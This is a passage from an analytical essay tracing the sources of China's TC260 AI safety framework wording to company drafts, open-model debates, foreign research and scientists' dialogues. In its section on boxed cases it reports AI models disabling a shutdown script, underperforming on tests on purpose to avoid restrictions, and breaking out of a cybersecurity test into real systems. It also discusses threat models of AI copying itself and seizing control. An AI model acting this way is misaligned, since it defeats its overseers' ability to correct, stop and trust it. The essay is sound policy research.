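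Part of the draft openly repeats state language. It cites the Global AI Governance Initiative in footnotes where it discusses AI's importance for humanity's fate and closing the "intelligence divide". It also repeats the Initiative's call for a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of security, which TC260 also uses in the Framework.

The paper's own argument is mostly for patience. It warns that people who are too excited about a technology start to treat possible risks as if they had already arrived, which leads governments to regulate too much and too early. "Not developing is the greatest insecurity and the greatest risk," it says, nearly repeating what Zhou Hongyi of 360 had said the year before. It also argues that governments should learn from industry practice, because only people who develop and apply AI on the front line can directly perceive its risks. A passage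 on the importance of science praises the computing services of cloud companies, "including Alibaba Cloud".

Several of the draft's ideas can be compared with what the state wrote later:

| Draft by Alibaba and Tsinghua, mid-2024 | Later state text | Evidence of shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of the AI system itself, and risks that it enables | Inherent and application risks, Framework 1.0 | Some, but the idea came from academic meetings |
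| Countries should discuss recognising each other's test results | Platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments, Action Plan of 2025 | Some, but the idea is common in trade policy |
| Support for open-source communities | Safety guidelines for open-source communities, Action Plan of 2025 | Weak, because the state had backed open source since 2017 |
| Don't regulate too early | Innovation as the "first priority" (第一要务), Framework 3.0 | Weak, because the Party has long used this phrase for development |
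| Loss of control results from technical flaws | AI may try to seize control, Framework 1.0 | None |

The similarity in the first row may not mean that TC260 borrowed from the draft. TC260 built its catalogue on almost the same division, and in version 3.0 it describes the second class as "application-enabled" (应用赋能), where the draft has "system-enabled" (系统赋能). But according to the draft, this part was compiled from experts' remarks at public and closed-door meetings, at Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and elsewhere, and TC260's drafters could have heard the same experts. *Funeng* (赋能, "enable" or "empower") is also one of the most overused words in Chinese technology writing.

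Mutual recognition of tests would save money for Alibaba, which sells cloud services in many countries, because a model that passed one country's tests wouldn't have to repeat them in the next. Chinese trade officials want the same for Chinese exports in general, so they could have arrived at the idea without Alibaba.

The last row is evidence that the paper did not shape TC260's text on loss of control, the subject foreign readers care about most. The paper treats loss of control mainly as a matter of faulty technology connected to the physical world, such as a self-driving car. It mentions that some leading experts want red lines for systems that begin to deceive people, but adds that science has to advance before anyone can define or enforce such lines. TC260's sentence about an AI that copies itself and seizes power must have come from somewhere else.

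### Open and closed models

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the model, and anyone with enough computing power can run it, retrain it or remove its safeguards. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can correct it or cut off a criminal's account. Many of China's best-known models are open, including DeepSeek's, Moonshot's and Zhipu's, so official wording on publishing weights directly affects these companies.

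Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 warned in it that a flaw in an open model can spread to every product built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The only countermeasure TC260 proposed was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find "unsatisfying". This assessment would help a company that builds a medical assistant on a faulty open model, but it would not stop a criminal from training a sound one to write ransomware.

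In version 3.0, TC260 covered closed and then open models in one entry on unreliable safety mechanisms. The committee writes that the makers of closed models design the safeguards alone, that the rules are opaque, and that outsiders can hardly audit or verify them. It adds that users can't adjust the safeguards, which are poor at telling one situation from another. For open models, the entry describes safeguards that people can remove and copies that nobody can update.

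Two months earlier, on the day of Xi's keynote, Zhipu had told Yicai that real safety comes from openness. Three days after the release of version 3.0, Eric Xu of Huawei said that only the makers of American models may know how sophisticated they are. All three statements rest on the idea that outsiders can't trust what they can't inspect. This similarity alone doesn't show that the companies persuaded TC260 to adopt the idea.

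The complaint that users can't adjust a closed model's safeguards supports that reading, because it resembles a sales argument for open models, whose makers advertise that customers can adapt them. But it can also be a safety argument. A hospital might want its assistant to refuse questions about drug doses that a general chatbot would answer, and with a closed model the hospital has to ask the vendor to make that change.

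The state had its own reasons to write the passage. As the draft by Alibaba and Tsinghua notes, the government made "open source and openness" a basic principle of its AI plan in 2017, before Zhipu existed. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that open models help Beijing build a domestic chip industry and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. The leading closed models are American, so an official who wanted to cast doubt on American safety measures would also have mentioned closed models first. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) concludes that open weights have so far suited both the industry and Beijing, so the text alone can't show whether one persuaded the other.

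The companies' interests also differ. By mid-2024 Alibaba had both a closed version of its Tongyi model and the open Qwen2, so a sentence criticizing closed models would have helped its open-model business and hurt its closed-model business. If Zhipu had written the entry, it probably wouldn't have added that nobody can repair the copies of an open model.

Better evidence would have to come from the drafting process. If TC260 published its drafts, the June draft might list only the faults of open models. If the sentence on closed models then appeared in August, after Zhipu had complained in a comment that users can't adjust those models' safeguards, company influence would be the best explanation. Companies would also probably have lobbied if the CAC wanted to stop the release of the most capable open models but the final text let companies decide for themselves.

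Such a conflict may be coming. Shen (2026) quotes the researcher Mark Witzke in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*. Witzke expects that China may find open models too dangerous to release once they approach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos in hacking and biology. The Jamestown Foundation sees signs of "tiered governance" (分级管理), which could mean stricter rules for riskier models. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the question is still undecided. In July, Xi encouraged open source in the first of his four observations but demanded control in the second, and Webster thinks it was a mistake to treat the first as settling the matter.

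Companies are also less absolute in practice than in their slogans. Zhipu released its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages in September 2026, according to Wagner and Lindblad's *AI Safety in China*. Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference report of November, which calls for coordinated governance of open models so that people can detect risks promptly and trace who is responsible. The report also found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it examined had stable arrangements for governing supply chains and open-source systems.

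### The experiments behind the boxed cases

TC260 attributes the first boxed text in version 3.0, on models that act against their operators, to "industry reports" (业界相关报道), and the second, on AI-led cyberattacks, to "research and tests". It names no laboratory, company or model. Most of the cases are still recognisable to anyone who has followed the foreign research:

- **Disabling a shutdown script.** In May 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, reported that OpenAI's o3 had rewritten a script that was meant to switch it off, so that it could go on solving maths problems.
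- **Underperforming on purpose.** In December 2024 the London organisation Apollo Research described models that gave wrong answers in an arithmetic test after they had read that a high score would lead to restrictions on them.
- **Breaking into real systems to raise a score.** This fits the two OpenAI models that left a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, an incident *Qiushi*'s website had described in July 2026.

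The match with Palisade's work is especially close, since TC260 mentions both altering and disabling the script. So these passages seem to be Chinese summaries of foreign research. Chinese companies could have told TC260 about similar behaviour in their own models, but nothing in the text suggests that they did. The best-known Chinese case, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also became public through a foreign institute.

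Palisade's critics argued that the result may show a model following its main task too literally, not one that wants to survive. Because the box leaves out the names, a Chinese engineer who reads only the box can't look up the experiment and judge the critics' argument for herself. TC260's own heading, "unintended autonomous behaviour", at least doesn't attribute a wish for survival to the models.

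### Scientists who write on both sides

The 2024 sentence about AI seizing control also has a likely scientific source. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues warned that autonomous systems with undesirable goals might acquire resources and copy themselves across servers to avoid human intervention. A first version had been online since October 2023, and TC260 warned about self-copying AI in February and September 2024. Gu and colleagues cite the *Science* paper, so advisers in Beijing were evidently reading it that summer.

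The paper doesn't account for everything in TC260's sentence. In 2024 and 2025, the committee made its warning depend on an AI becoming self-aware, a condition the paper's warning doesn't have. The committee may have taken it from popular discussion, in which people such as Zhou Hongyi had been predicting conscious machines.

The paper is also partly Chinese. Yao and Xue Lan, two of its authors, are professors at Tsinghua, and Xue has also chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance. A Chinese official who takes an idea from such a paper may have heard it from a colleague rather than read it in translation.

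Yao also helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Bengio, Stuart Russell (a computer scientist at Berkeley) and Zhang Yaqin (a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua). The group has met five times since October 2023, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, it proposed red lines for AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, helps build weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives its makers. TC260 included most of these dangers among the 26 risks in Framework 1.0, but did not tell developers to stop at any of them.

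Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports the latest statement, in which scientists in London warned in April 2026 that groups with little technical skill could master some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. Five months later, TC260 wrote in version 3.0 that attackers can carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. The timing fits borrowing, but TC260 would probably have written about the subject without the scientists. Anthropic had also announced Mythos in April, and the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws alarmed governments and companies everywhere. TC260 did not repeat the scientists' one-year estimate, which would have been a distinctive sign of borrowing.

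There are further contacts. SCAI (2025), a conference in Singapore on AI safety research, lists Lu Chaochao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and OpenAI's head of safety systems. It also lists a Wang Jingyu of Tsinghua, very possibly the Wang Jingyu who co-wrote the draft with Alibaba. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published two months before Framework 3.0, has a section on how to assess the risk of losing control. In the same month, Fudan University released a report on superintelligence, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues' *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026). Its advisers included an expert from a state standards institute and a robotics researcher from Manchester.

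Standards experts meet the same people repeatedly. Wei Kai of CAICT and John Higgins of the International AI Governance Association led the World Internet Conference's 2025 report on AI standards, *全球人工智能标准发展报告*. Its contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime, as well as Nokia's Shanghai company, the International Telecommunication Union and the European standards office in China. Wei, Higgins and Liu Jiaqi of Huawei all appear again in the conference's safety report a year later. A phrase that these experts share could have started with any of them.

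CAICT is unusually open about borrowing. In the preface to *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risk published in the same month as the Safety Commitments, CAICT's researchers say that they drew widely on international action, other economies' efforts and industry practice. This is direct evidence of a common source for CAICT's documents.

Geopolitechs writes that many academic debates on AI governance seem to have limited influence on policy, because the government has become more cautious about new laws. This is probably right about laws. Two groups of Chinese scholars published drafts of a comprehensive AI law in 2023 and 2024, and China still doesn't have one. Scientists seem to have had more success getting technical risks added to voluntary catalogues, which is a much smaller step for the government than passing a law.

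### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's thresholds

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI and released in July 2025, is the most detailed attempt to bring the foreign approach into China. Both organizations were well placed to influence the state. The laboratory belongs to CnAISDA, and one of the laboratory's researchers explained the state's Framework 2.0 on the CAC's website.

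The framework has a green zone below its yellow lines, where a developer can release a model and keep monitoring it. A developer whose model crosses a yellow line should add safeguards and limit who can use it, and should stop if the model reaches a red line.

The laboratory also applied the method to recent models and published the results that month. None had crossed a red line. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and for strategic deception, though some reasoning models were in the yellow. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were good at changing people's minds. The tests gave other researchers specific questions and scores to dispute, which a statement of principle would not have done.

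The five-level scale that TC260 published two months later grades an application by its use, intelligence and scale, while the laboratory starts with what the model could do in the wrong hands or by itself. If a small firm used a model only to sort invoices, TC260's three factors would point to a low grade, even if the model could guide a beginner through making a toxin. By the laboratory's method, the same model might have crossed a red line, in which case nobody should release it for any use.

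Version 3.0 brought TC260 closer to the laboratory in vocabulary but not in method. TC260 now describes deceptive models, which the laboratory had tested for a year earlier, but it still uses its three factors for grading. Capability thresholds appear in the World Internet Conference's safety report. The foreign approach has therefore reached research frameworks and conference reports, while TC260 has adopted the dangers it describes without the duty to stop.

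The reason may be practical, since sector regulators can apply TC260's factors without testing a model, which suits a health department with no AI laboratory. Companies may also have objected to red lines, or officials may not have wanted to slow the industry. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

### Company-made, research-made or state-made

Most passages in the Framework have more than one possible parent, but the evidence is uneven:

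| Passage | Most likely origin | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response | State | Copied from Xi's keynote |
| Complaint about blocked supply chains | State | Same wording as the 2023 Initiative |
| "Agile governance" (敏捷治理) | Research | University experts used it in 2019 |
| AI that acquires resources and copies itself | Research, Chinese and foreign | Earlier scientific papers |
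| Models that refuse to shut down or hide their abilities | Foreign research | Recognisable experiments |
| Risks of agents' tools, permissions and memory | Engineers, including companies' | Similar foreign list and Chinese white paper |
| Faults of closed models | Companies or state | Both gain from it |

"Agile governance", the principle that rules should adapt quickly as a technology changes, shows how a research idea becomes an official one. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) recounts that an expert group of university researchers, set up by the science ministry, included agile governance among eight principles for AI published in June 2019. A month earlier, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had supported a separate set of principles, and AIIA had released its pledge on self-discipline. In a 2023 white paper, Alibaba called for "agile governance" and for classifying risks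 over AI's whole life cycle. TC260 made agile governance a principle of its Framework a year later. Government-appointed scholars had already made the phrase respectable before Alibaba's paper, so Alibaba looks like one more user of it, although comparing only that paper with the Framework would suggest that the company had shaped the state's text.

The phrase "always under human control", which seems to be Xi's, also has earlier sources. The government's expert committee included it (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下) in its 2021 ethical norms for AI, next to people's right to stop an AI system at any time. The Global AI Governance Initiative used the same Chinese words two years later. "Human control" was also the title of one of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which a largely Western group of researchers drew up in California. The idea was therefore international, and a committee of Chinese scholars probably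 supplied the official wording. Diplomats then took it up, Xi repeated it, and TC260 copied it from him. A company that uses the phrase today is almost certainly echoing the state.
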